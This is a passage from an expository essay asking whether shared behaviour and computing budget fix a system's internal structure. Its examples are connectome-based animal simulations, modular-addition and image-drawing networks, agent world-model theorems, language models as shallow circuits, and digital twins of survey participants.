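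The worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about either animal. They think the worm's connectome served only as a source of varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well because all the learning happened in the trained network. Zhang and colleagues had already made a simulated worm crawl with a controller that wasn't based on the worm's connectome, so a simulation can reproduce the worm's movement without its wiring. A simulation can also include the wiring without producing that movement.

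Brunton and colleagues did not test the claim about random networks, and their reviewers asked them to replace the connectome with a random or shuffled one. Two reviewers also doubted that the wiring was irrelevant, because worms crawl and flies walk rhythmically, and the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. That seems possible, but the signals from the walking fly's body were also rhythmic, and Vaxenburg's controller made the same body walk without any connectome. If a shuffled worm connectome worked equally well, the specific connections would be unnecessary. Worse walking would support the reviewers' doubt, though a rhythm that suits both animals would still be far from an emulation of either.

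One reviewer also asked how the researchers could have known their model was meaningless if they had chosen a less absurd combination. If they had used a fly's brain and made the same mistakes, the walking would have looked just as good and the model would have been much more convincing.

### Matching behaviour and budget together

None of these groups compared two simulations with both the same behaviour and the same computing budget. The closest pair is Vaxenburg's walking controller and the digital sphinx, because they move the same fly body. But they were trained on different recordings by different methods, and Vaxenburg's controller also moves the head and abdomen and controls how firmly the feet stick to the ground. Nobody set a common limit on their size or running time.

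The published figures are also hard to compare. Shiu's model has 127,400 neurons and one adjustable number, while the sphinx has 302 fixed neurons attached to a trained network. By neuron count alone, the sphinx is about 400 times smaller, but that count leaves out the network trained to make it walk.

Running times have a similar problem. Vaxenburg and colleagues needed about 69 milliseconds on one processor core to simulate 10 milliseconds of walking, and about 422 to simulate 10 milliseconds of flight. The physics of the body took 23 milliseconds of the walking time and 56 of the flight time, and the rest includes other software as well as the controller. Training took around a billion simulated steps for walking and 100 million for flight, but a budget for training is different from a budget for running the finished controller.

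A fair comparison would give several controllers the same body, the same recordings and the same limit on components and steps. One controller could be feedforward, another could have the connections of the fly's nerve cord, and a third could have those connections shuffled. If all three walked equally well, walking and the limit together would not determine the wiring. If only the real wiring succeeded, walking and the limit would rule out many alternatives. The result might also depend on the behaviour. One of the sphinx's reviewers pointed out that copying a short stretch of movement may be a simple computational task, and another suspected that navigating by sight would be harder than walking for a controller with the worm's wiring.

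Each of these controllers could pass as a fly if judged only by its walking. To find out which of them works like a fly internally, an experimenter would have to silence a particular neuron in the animal and its counterpart in the simulation, then compare the effects. Shiu's model can be tested this way because each of its neurons represents a particular fly neuron, and it failed the test with Phantom and Usnea. Vaxenburg's controller and the sphinx can't be tested this way because they have no such counterparts.

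## Neural networks trained to give the same outputs

Nobody has yet compared simulated animals that share a body, a set of recordings and a computing limit, but researchers have often made similar comparisons between small neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start at random values. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The error normally depends only on the outputs, so training doesn't specify how the weights should produce them.

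Two networks with the same units and connections use the same memory and number of steps. If training also gives them the same outputs, their behaviour and computing budget are nearly fixed. Behaviour and budget together therefore don't rule out any differences that remain between the networks.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They concluded that some networks use a method they call Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, while others use a new one they call Pizza.

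Both methods first place the numbers round a circle. On a 12-hour clock they are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Clock adds the angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. Pizza finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the total angle, or exactly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the same result as Clock in either case.

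| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place 8 and 6 on the circle | 240° and 180° | 240° and 180° |
| Combine them | Add the angles: 420°, or 60° | Take the midpoint: 210°, at 0.87 of the radius |
| Double the angle | Not needed | 420°, or 60° |
| Read off the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Score for the answer 2 | 1 | 0.87 |

Pizza can double the angle approximately without multiplying the inputs together. If the midpoint has coordinates *x* and *y*, the network can calculate

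|*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2

and treat the results as the coordinates of a new point. Here *x* is −0.75 and *y* is −0.433, so the new point is at (0.317, 0.612). Its angle is about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock is still 2.

Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, which has no direction, so the method cannot find the answer. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors. The network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the full network got them all.

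There are only 3,481 possible sums, so a tester who sees only the final answers can try them all and establish that a Clock network and a Pizza network are equivalent. But each network chooses its answer by scoring every possible answer and picking the highest. In a Pizza network, the right answer's score falls as the two numbers being added get further apart, so a tester who could read the scores could tell the networks apart.

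The two example networks had similar but not identical computing budgets. Both were transformers, networks with an attention mechanism that adjusts how much each part of the input contributes. The Pizza network's attention was constant, so it lacked an easy way to multiply the inputs. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks of the same width with different strengths of attention, and found a clear switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

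### One algorithm or two

Later work disputes that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong's group had published. They grouped neurons whose activity repeats at the same rate round the circle and analysed each group as a whole. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, and the points formed the same filled disc. Activity in both networks was also strongest when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza.

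They also proved that the Clock pattern cannot arise in the first layer if each neuron's response is a sum of two simple waves, one for each number, and the waves' positions follow the same statistical distribution for both numbers. They report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions. But a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so even on their account the structure depends somewhat on the network's design.

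*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the networks share as an approximate use of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick out one.

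Part of this dispute is about the level of description. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the scores depend on the distance between the numbers. The Pizza network gets 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. That difference remains even if the two networks share an abstract algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran every input to establish that Pizza networks double the angle, without working out how the layer does it. So the networks are weaker evidence for two algorithms than they first seemed, though they do show that the same answers can come from different weights and different scores.

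### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose behaviour and budget match more closely. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every point produces a picture that completely records its behaviour at that resolution.

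Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourite images from a set of 15 and the program bred variations of the networks that had produced them. One line of breeding led to a network that produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same units and connections, gave it random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images look identical.

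The researchers then plotted each unit's activity across the picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

Changing the weights one at a time also affected the two networks differently. In the bred network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distort the picture without any recognisable meaning. Perhaps the trained network is just as orderly, but its features are spread over combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely, because changing many weights together in random directions gave similar results.

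They call the bred network's organisation "unified" and "factored", because it represents each feature once and keeps features separate, and the trained network's "fractured" and "entangled". Changing the weights reveals differences that normal behaviour doesn't, as heat does in the crab's stomach circuit. Further training can also reveal them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such pairs of networks to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new, and reports that unified, factored representations resist it.

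This is strong evidence that networks with the same complete behaviour and the same set of units and connections can be organised differently. It doesn't show how common each kind of organisation is, because the skull is a tiny task and a favourite example from Picbreeder, a site with thousands of images. The difference between the two networks seems to come from their history. Visitors to Picbreeder kept changing their minds about what they wanted, which favoured networks that could vary in interesting ways, whereas the other network was trained to produce a single picture from the start.

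### How much recurrent networks vary

To measure how much a network's structure depends on its random starting weights, researchers have to train many networks on the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that recurrent networks with identical training settings can reach qualitatively different solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, producing a wave of a given frequency, comparing two pulses after a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. In the basic experiment, they trained 50 networks of 128 units on each task and stopped training each network when its error fell below a set limit.

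They compared the networks' weights, activity and behaviour. Before measuring the difference in weights, they matched up the units of two networks as well as possible, so that differences in how the units were labelled would not count. For activity, they compared the rules by which each network's activity changes from one step to the next. For behaviour, they tested the networks on trials with longer delays or longer sequences than any in training, and measured how much the errors varied.

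Harder tasks, such as handling more channels at once, made the networks' patterns of activity over time more alike but their weights less alike. The networks behaved more alike on the longer trials. The results for activity and behaviour support what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle, that there are fewer ways to do a harder task, but the results for weights do not.

Larger networks and penalties that favour simpler weights made all three more alike. Larger networks varied less even though extra units allow more possible structures, so training must reach only some of the structures that would work, and larger networks must end up in a narrower range of them.

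*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) confirms that ordinary training misses many solutions. Its method penalises a new network when the activity of earlier networks can be used to predict the new network's activity. Ordinary networks often store information by settling into a stable state, but the new ones stored it in patterns of activity that kept changing. Some of the new networks also performed better in difficult conditions that were not part of their training. Comparing only networks from ordinary training therefore underestimates how much internal structure can vary while behaviour stays the same.

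### Two budgets for one memory

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show that the kind of budget matters as well as its size. In their task, a network receives one pulse and, after a fixed delay, must output the pulse's size. Its output at other times doesn't matter.

They first looked for networks with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. The best solution is a single pattern of activity that hardly fades, so the network holds the number until it is needed. Ordinary training finds much the same solution.

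They then minimised the total activity instead. A network can save activity by passing a faint signal along a chain of patterns, each stronger than the last, so that the signal peaks when the output is due and then dies away. The least possible total activity is proportional to the delay divided by the number of units, so a chain twice as long needs about half as much activity for the same delay. But the chain needs large weights, and noise easily disrupts it.

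Both networks store the number correctly, one in a steady state and the other in a moving signal. Limiting the weights favours the steady state, while limiting activity favours the moving signal. This matters for comparisons with brains, because real neurons use energy when they fire and ordinary training doesn't penalise activity. Qian and Pehlevan also found that in networks with little activity, the strongest patterns were not the ones with the most influence on the output, so an experimenter who recorded only the strongest patterns could miss the most influential ones.

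*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also finds that several structures can produce the same input-output relationship, and likens this to degeneracy in nerve circuits. The relative independence of the units that produce a slow rhythm largely persisted across training runs. The paper recommends repeating the training many times to separate such features from accidents of a single run.

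### Whether large models converge

Large models might leave less room for such variety. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different data, such as pictures and text, are coming to represent the world in the same way. They compared models by checking which items each one represents as similar. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

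The small networks give this hypothesis mixed support. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say their results restore the possibility that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, which Clock and Pizza had seemed to refute. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same change that made the networks' activity more alike made their weights less alike. Qian and Pehlevan's result means that even if the strongest patterns in two networks match, the patterns that control the output might still differ.

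Kumar and colleagues doubt that better performance implies better internal organisation. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. But when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They infer that it used different procedures to add different kinds of object. They accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the errors could disappear while the separate procedures remained, as the perfect skull shows. This is possible, but correct answers are equally consistent with a single shared procedure. An experimenter could test this by disabling whatever a model uses to count bricks and checking whether it can still count apples.

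### What success on many tasks requires

Some theorists have tried to prove that capable systems must share certain structures. In 2025 Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its world.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with a fixed probability. We ask it to push 100 times and give it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first move. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. When *k* is 0, it will normally choose "more than *k*", and as we raise *k* it will eventually switch. If it switches at 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes. By asking similar questions about every action in every situation, we could recover the probabilities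 of all outcomes from the robot's choices. Longer sequences of pushes give more accurate estimates.

The theorem assumes that the world's rules don't change and that the agent sees everything relevant, never chooses at random, and does reasonably well even on the goal it handles worst. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know*, a post about a 2026 paper by the same author, describes theorems that relax most of these conditions. The theorems allow agents to choose at random and require them to do well only on average. They also cover partial observability, in which an agent sees only part of its situation. This was the hard case because an agent's choice may depend on things it cannot see, so one choice no longer reveals one probability.

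Partial observability also makes memory necessary. Suppose a robot sees a red or a blue card, walks down a corridor, and must turn left at the end after red and right after blue. The corridor looks the same in both cases, so the robot can do well only if its internal state still depends on the card when it reaches the end. The theorem on memory generalises this to any tasks that require distinguishing two histories with the same latest observation. Its reasoning is close to that behind the minimal machine, which has different states for histories with different futures, but the theorem doesn't require perfect performance or a complete record of behaviour.

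However, the robot can forget the card's colour if no task depends on it. The post acknowledges that no such theorem can prove that an agent must keep a distinction that is irrelevant to its goals. How much structure the theorems establish therefore depends on the range of tasks.

They also show less about the form of that structure than the phrase "world model" suggests. We worked out the door's probability from the robot's choices alone, so a large enough lookup table of good choices would pass the same test. The table would contain the information, but it need not have a separate part that represents the door and that the robot consults when planning.

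Another of the 2026 results is that if two agents come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on the same family of tasks, an invertible mapping connects their internal representations, so we could calculate either one from the other. This can hold only for what the tasks test. The two-state and four-state parity machines both give perfect reports, but no invertible mapping connects two states with four. The mapping also does not preserve the wiring, as the two versions of Kanai and Ma's register system show.

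*What Capable Agents Must Know* suggests that capable agents will also be conscious, but says this is unproven. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who discussed the work with the author, objected that consciousness might depend on how the required components are connected. The author thinks this unlikely, partly because people are all conscious even though their brains are wired differently, but does not rule it out.

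### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

The theorems do not settle whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal structure, which typically means that it searches for ways to reach its goals. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* collects work on this question, including the March 2026 post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, which argues that large language models are capable without this structure.

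In 2019, the post's author would have expected systems as capable as today's to pursue their goals ruthlessly, but current models mostly don't. The author suggests this is because a model is a huge collection of short procedures, or circuits. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model runs its input through about a hundred layers, so no circuit can have many steps in a row. The circuits share units, so the model can hold far more circuits than it has units. Another shallow process selects the circuits that fit the input, and the output of one circuit can serve as input for the next.

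The main evidence is that models facing a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to make a better plan. This is the author's impression, not a measurement.

Such a model would be very different from Block's machine. The post's very speculative guess is that a model with a trillion weights holds fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> circuits, whereas McDermott estimated that the table for an hour's conversation would have about 10<sup>18,350</sup> entries. A circuit also computes its output from its input, so one circuit can replace many entries. One commenter thought that networks that had learned arithmetic must contain something deeper than shallow circuits, and another replied that the circuit for modular addition is shallow. It needs only one layer of a transformer to compute all 3,481 sums.

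A limit on the number of sequential steps can rule out one way of doing a task without ruling out the task itself. For example, a single recurrent unit takes 1,024 steps to report the parity of 1,024 inputs. A shallow circuit that combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds.

Several commenters also pointed out that simple logic gates, though each is as shallow as a circuit can be, can together carry out any program. A model that reasons in writing runs again for every token and can use what it has already written, which allows a much longer chain of steps. The post explicitly leaves open how this affects the argument.

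It does argue that the chain is weak because each token carries only about ten bits of information. Commenters answered that when the model processes a later token, it can also use the activity that earlier tokens produced in previous layers, which holds far more than ten bits. This reply seems the most damaging, because it means a plan could persist inside the model without appearing in the text. Others compared the model to a person, whose individual thoughts may also come from crude mechanisms and amount to reasoning only when they occur in sequence.

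*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) instead makes the behavioural claim that a model can do tasks that closely resemble some in its training data, and no others. The theory predicts that a task's rarity will matter more for models than for people, for example when somebody changes the rules of chess slightly. Testing the theory requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds, since otherwise we could explain any success by calling the tasks similar. Even if the prediction held, it would not show that the model is a table, because a general procedure shaped by training on common tasks could also fail on rare ones.

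## Programs that imitate a particular person

A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it can answer as many different characters. To make it imitate one person, somebody has to give it information about that person. Researchers call the result a digital twin. It has no body and produces only text, but its answers are easy to compare with the person's own.

### How to build a digital twin

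The simplest method is prompting, which means putting information about the person in the model's input without changing its weights. The prompt might contain the person's age and occupation, an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on text by the person, or on the answers of many people. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, mentions an early case in which the language model GPT-2 was trained on years of chat logs to imitate Gwern. The essay gives no score for the imitation, only that Gwern reacted with horror, then laughter.

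Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, propose a method that combines prompting with corrections by the person being imitated. They take the term "sideloading" from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die adjusts a model of himself until it is indistinguishable from him. The person first writes down a few hundred facts about themselves, starting with those that best predict their behaviour. Age, birthplace and native language rank near the top, the name of a school literature teacher ranks much lower, and a forgotten phone number has no predictive value. The model always reads this list. It searches a second file when it needs a particular memory, and takes the person's style from chat logs in a third. The person then talks to the "sideload" and corrects it, for instance by adding a rule that it should be less rude.

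Turchin made a sideload of himself in about a month. He estimated that it got 70% of the facts about his life right and captured 20% of his style and personality, but had almost no valuable new ideas of the kind he might have. These are his own estimates, and he doesn't include an important comparison with a model that knew only his age and nationality.

### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of such programs in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions as that participant would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered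 the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

The twins gave the same answers as the participants they imitated 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by its participant's consistency. The average result, called normalised accuracy, was 0.85. Twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

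How close a match a score of 0.85 represents depends on how well a program could do without knowing anything about the person. Park and colleagues reported this baseline in a 2026 revision, which used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and left out 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average accuracies.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by the person's own consistency | Share of the possible improvement over the commonest answer |
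|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A program that gives everybody the same answers therefore gets a normalised score of 0.75, and demographic facts add almost nothing. The interview makes a real difference. With the survey answers as well, the model achieves about two-thirds of the improvement that would bring it level with the person's own consistency. (Four of the researchers now have a stake in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study before it existed.)

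A twin could reach a normalised score of 1 and still not behave like the person. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest. Her answers on two different days agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A program that always answers yes agrees with her 80% of the time, so its normalised score is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. It predicts her answers better than her own answers from another day do, because it leaves out her variability. A behaviourally equivalent program would have to answer no as often as she does.

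The participants also played five games with real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews did not improve the twins' predictions in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from the participants' by an average of 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographics alone. Assuming that everyone makes the average choice also gives an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. A model that the researchers had fine-tuned on participants' answers had the lowest error of any model, 0.24, and it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

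### Testing twins on new questions

The interview data are not public, so other researchers built a dataset that anyone can use. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and background, and included several well-known psychological experiments. They gave partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. By this measure, people matched their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy. The twins reached about 72%, or 88% of the human figure.

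In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared the participants' responses with their twins' on 164 measures.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
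| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers, rather than demographic facts alone, improved accuracy by only 0.002, which is within the range of chance. But it improved the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others on a question also have twins that score higher. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics gives both a 3. A twin with more information might give them 3 and 5, which is equally inaccurate but puts the two people in the right order.

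The correlation must be calculated across people to show anything about individuals. Nearly everyone enjoys holidays more than dental appointments, so a program that gives everyone the same ratings will agree closely with each person's pattern across questions, even though it cannot tell any two people apart. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024 but calculated them across questions for each person. A program can also have a low average error without telling people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which predicted personality scores from people's own writing, found that many models' predictions stayed close to what they would predict for anybody, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

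The fullest records of people's circumstances give better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a German household panel from up to 766 answers each, then tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Their most accurate twins scored 78.8%, compared with 74.8% for the same model given only demographic facts. The highest correlation across people was 0.59, about three times that of Peng and colleagues. Many of the German questions concern work, housing and migration, and one fact about a person's circumstances often helps to predict another. Reactions to an unfamiliar experiment are probably much harder to predict from a survey.

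Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested behaviour more directly. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments that recorded every choice made by 208,021 participants, and measured the probability a model assigned to each person's actual response. Adding the participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. This is weaker evidence against interviews, since the personal information was much less detailed than a two-hour conversation. Binz and colleagues also found that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that the gap is growing in newer models. Most digital twins run on models trained this way.

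What people have said about themselves helps a model predict what else they will say, but so far it has helped much less in predicting what they do. Similarly, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona changes how it describes itself without a matching change in how it acts on tasks.

### The distance from behavioural equivalence

Even the best of these twins is far from equivalent to a person. The most accurate version in Park's revised study answers about 27 of every 100 survey questions differently from the person it imitates, while people differ from their own earlier answers on about 20. The tests also include only a few hundred multiple-choice questions, a tiny part of what a person could be asked.

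Most questions are also independent of one another. The twin reads the same interview before each small batch of questions, so it keeps imitating the person as she was at the interview unless somebody updates its prompt. A person remembers what happened earlier and may change her mind. The two rounds of Park's survey were only two weeks apart, and nobody has yet followed a twin and its person through years in which the person marries, loses a job or learns a language.

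The interface also leaves out voice, gestures, facial expressions and the time each answer takes. A judge who could ask anything, as in the kind of test Brunet proposes for personality clones, could also easily expose many twins. When Peng and colleagues asked factual questions, the twins tended to answer perfectly, unlike the people they imitate. A question about something the person has never heard of might be enough to expose the twin.

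These studies also provide very little evidence about what a limit on computation would rule out, because the twins' computing budgets are so different from a brain's. Kinzinger and Hartmann ran models with 14 to 30 billion weights on a single graphics chip. A common estimate for the brain, quoted in Gwern's essay, is 10<sup>15</sup> connections, more than 30,000 times as many, although a weight and a connection are not equivalent units. The brain also keeps a body alive and moving. The same weights produced all 500 of the German twins in turn, with only the prompt changed, so the part of such an imitator that is specific to one person can be very small, for example a few thousand words of interview.

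### How much information makes one person different from another

In an essay, Gwern asks how much information we would need to turn a generic human brain into a particular person's if we already had the generic one in a computer, and whether a small file could be enough.

How much information it takes to describe a particular person depends on which details count. If we need every connection in the brain and the state it is in, the essay's estimate is 8,000 terabytes. No diary could hold that much, since somebody who typed 100 words a minute through every waking moment would produce only about 22 gigabytes in a lifetime. But people remember far less than 8,000 terabytes, by one estimate. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tested how much people retain from reading and looking at pictures, and estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is 64 million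 times less than the estimate for the brain's connections.

Gwern thinks the difference between two people may be smaller still. Much of the brain performs functions that everyone shares, such as seeing and controlling movement. People's traits also correlate, so a few measurements predict many others. Intelligence and personality tests provide only 1 to 100 bits but are unusually informative for their size. A genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and a list of its differences from a reference genome might take up only a few megabytes. In twin studies of thousands of traits, genetic differences account for about half of the variation between people on average. Gwern also suggests collecting a person's emails, chat logs and diaries, and estimates that ten minutes of diary writing a day for 60 years would come to less than two megabytes.

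These estimates assume patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information. Gwern also assumes that random variation in people's answers isn't part of who they are, and that we can ignore a forgotten event as long as its effects on the person are visible. Someone who believes that identity depends on exact memories, or on the particular way a brain works, would need far more information.

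The essay's behavioural argument is also partly circular. It proposes that if a smaller system can predict or mimic a brain's outputs reasonably well, the size of that system is the brain's real complexity. But the smaller system shows only how much information the behaviour requires. The four-state parity machine behaves the same as the two-state one, yet it contains a record that the smaller machine lacks. A brain could likewise contain much that a compact imitator lacks.

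### Picking one person out of eight billion

Identifying one person among the eight billion alive takes only about 33 bits of information. Each yes-or-no question that halves the number of remaining candidates provides one bit. One question leaves four billion people, two leave two billion, and 33 are enough to leave only one, because 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion.

Real questions are less efficient. If a fraction *p* of people answer yes, the average information in an answer is

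−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

Kinzinger and Hartmann use a version of this formula to rank their survey questions. A yes-or-no question gives one bit if people split evenly, but only 0.47 bits on average if 90% answer yes, so we would need about 70 such questions. If 99% answer yes, we would need more than 400. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If exactly the same people like opera and ballet, we learn no more from asking about both than from asking about one.

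People's inconsistency increases the number of questions needed. Suppose our list contains everyone's earlier answers to questions that divide people evenly, and that people repeat their earlier answers 80% of the time, about the rate in Park's study. Each new answer then gives only about 0.28 bits of information about who in the list gave it, so we would need roughly 120 questions.

Even so, a long survey should easily provide the 33 bits required to identify one person among everyone alive. The 500 answers in Toubia's dataset would provide 50 bits even if each contributed only a tenth of a bit. Yet twins with all those answers in their prompts predicted people's answers to new questions poorly, with an average correlation of only 0.2.

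About 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from a list of everyone alive, but anything else we know about that person has to be in the list already. Everyone could have a different ten-digit number, which carries about 33 bits, but nobody could work out from the number how its owner would vote. To reproduce someone's answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions that each divide people evenly, we would need 1,000 bits, because the answers to the first 33 give no information about the other 967. Answers to real questions are correlated, which reduces this figure, and a good general model can use the correlations. But a person can also respond to endless new situations, in ways that depend on everything that has happened to her.

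### Other ways to reach a person's answers

A general model can use what it knows about people to produce an answer that the person it imitates would reach in another way. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For instance, if a woman mentions that she is enrolled in school, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work, whereas she already knows whether she has a job.

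Peng and colleagues' experiments include a clearer case, the default effect, which is people's tendency to keep whichever option has been preselected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to produce the same effect, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous experiment. A person might keep the preselected option to avoid effort or because she takes it as a recommendation, but she is very unlikely to be reproducing a published result.

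Very different programs can also predict people about equally well. In Park's revised study, boosted decision trees, which combine many short chains of yes-or-no rules, scored 72.6% on the social survey, while the best prompted language model scored 72.8%. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) builds twins from a short description of each person and explicit rules for when each part of it should affect an answer. These twins predict new answers about as well as language models that read the person's full survey record. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal behaviour, because two programs that are each right 73% of the time may be wrong about different questions. But these results mean that present levels of accuracy give no reason to favour one kind of internal structure, let alone the person's own.

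Turchin and Sitelew are more optimistic about structure. They argue that a sideload, meaning the imitated personality, may be organised like a human mind, because minds and language models both work by constantly predicting what comes next. They distinguish the sideload from the "sideload's AI" that computes it, which may contain much more knowledge than the person has. They compare the sideload to a mind and its AI to a brain.

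That comparison leaves out how the answers are produced. The model predicts from a description of a woman what someone like her would say, much as Block's programmers decided what Aunt Bertha would say. The woman's own brain has no such description to work from when she tastes a soup and decides she dislikes it. People do sometimes judge themselves from the outside, as when someone asked how generous she is thinks back over what she has given. For questions like that, the model and the person may use similar methods. A sideload can also write out a stream of private thoughts, as its prompt instructs, but these are more text from the same model and need not be the steps that led to its answer.

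A twin that matched more of a person's behaviour would need more of the information in her brain, in some form, such as a record that she once lived in Lisbon. In a prompted model this record can be a sentence that anybody could delete, while in her brain it may be spread over connections that also have other functions. Park and colleagues tried a crude version of this deletion by randomly removing 80% of each interview, and accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model apparently needed only a rough outline of the person for most of its correct answers.

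## Which patterns an imitator would have to share with the person

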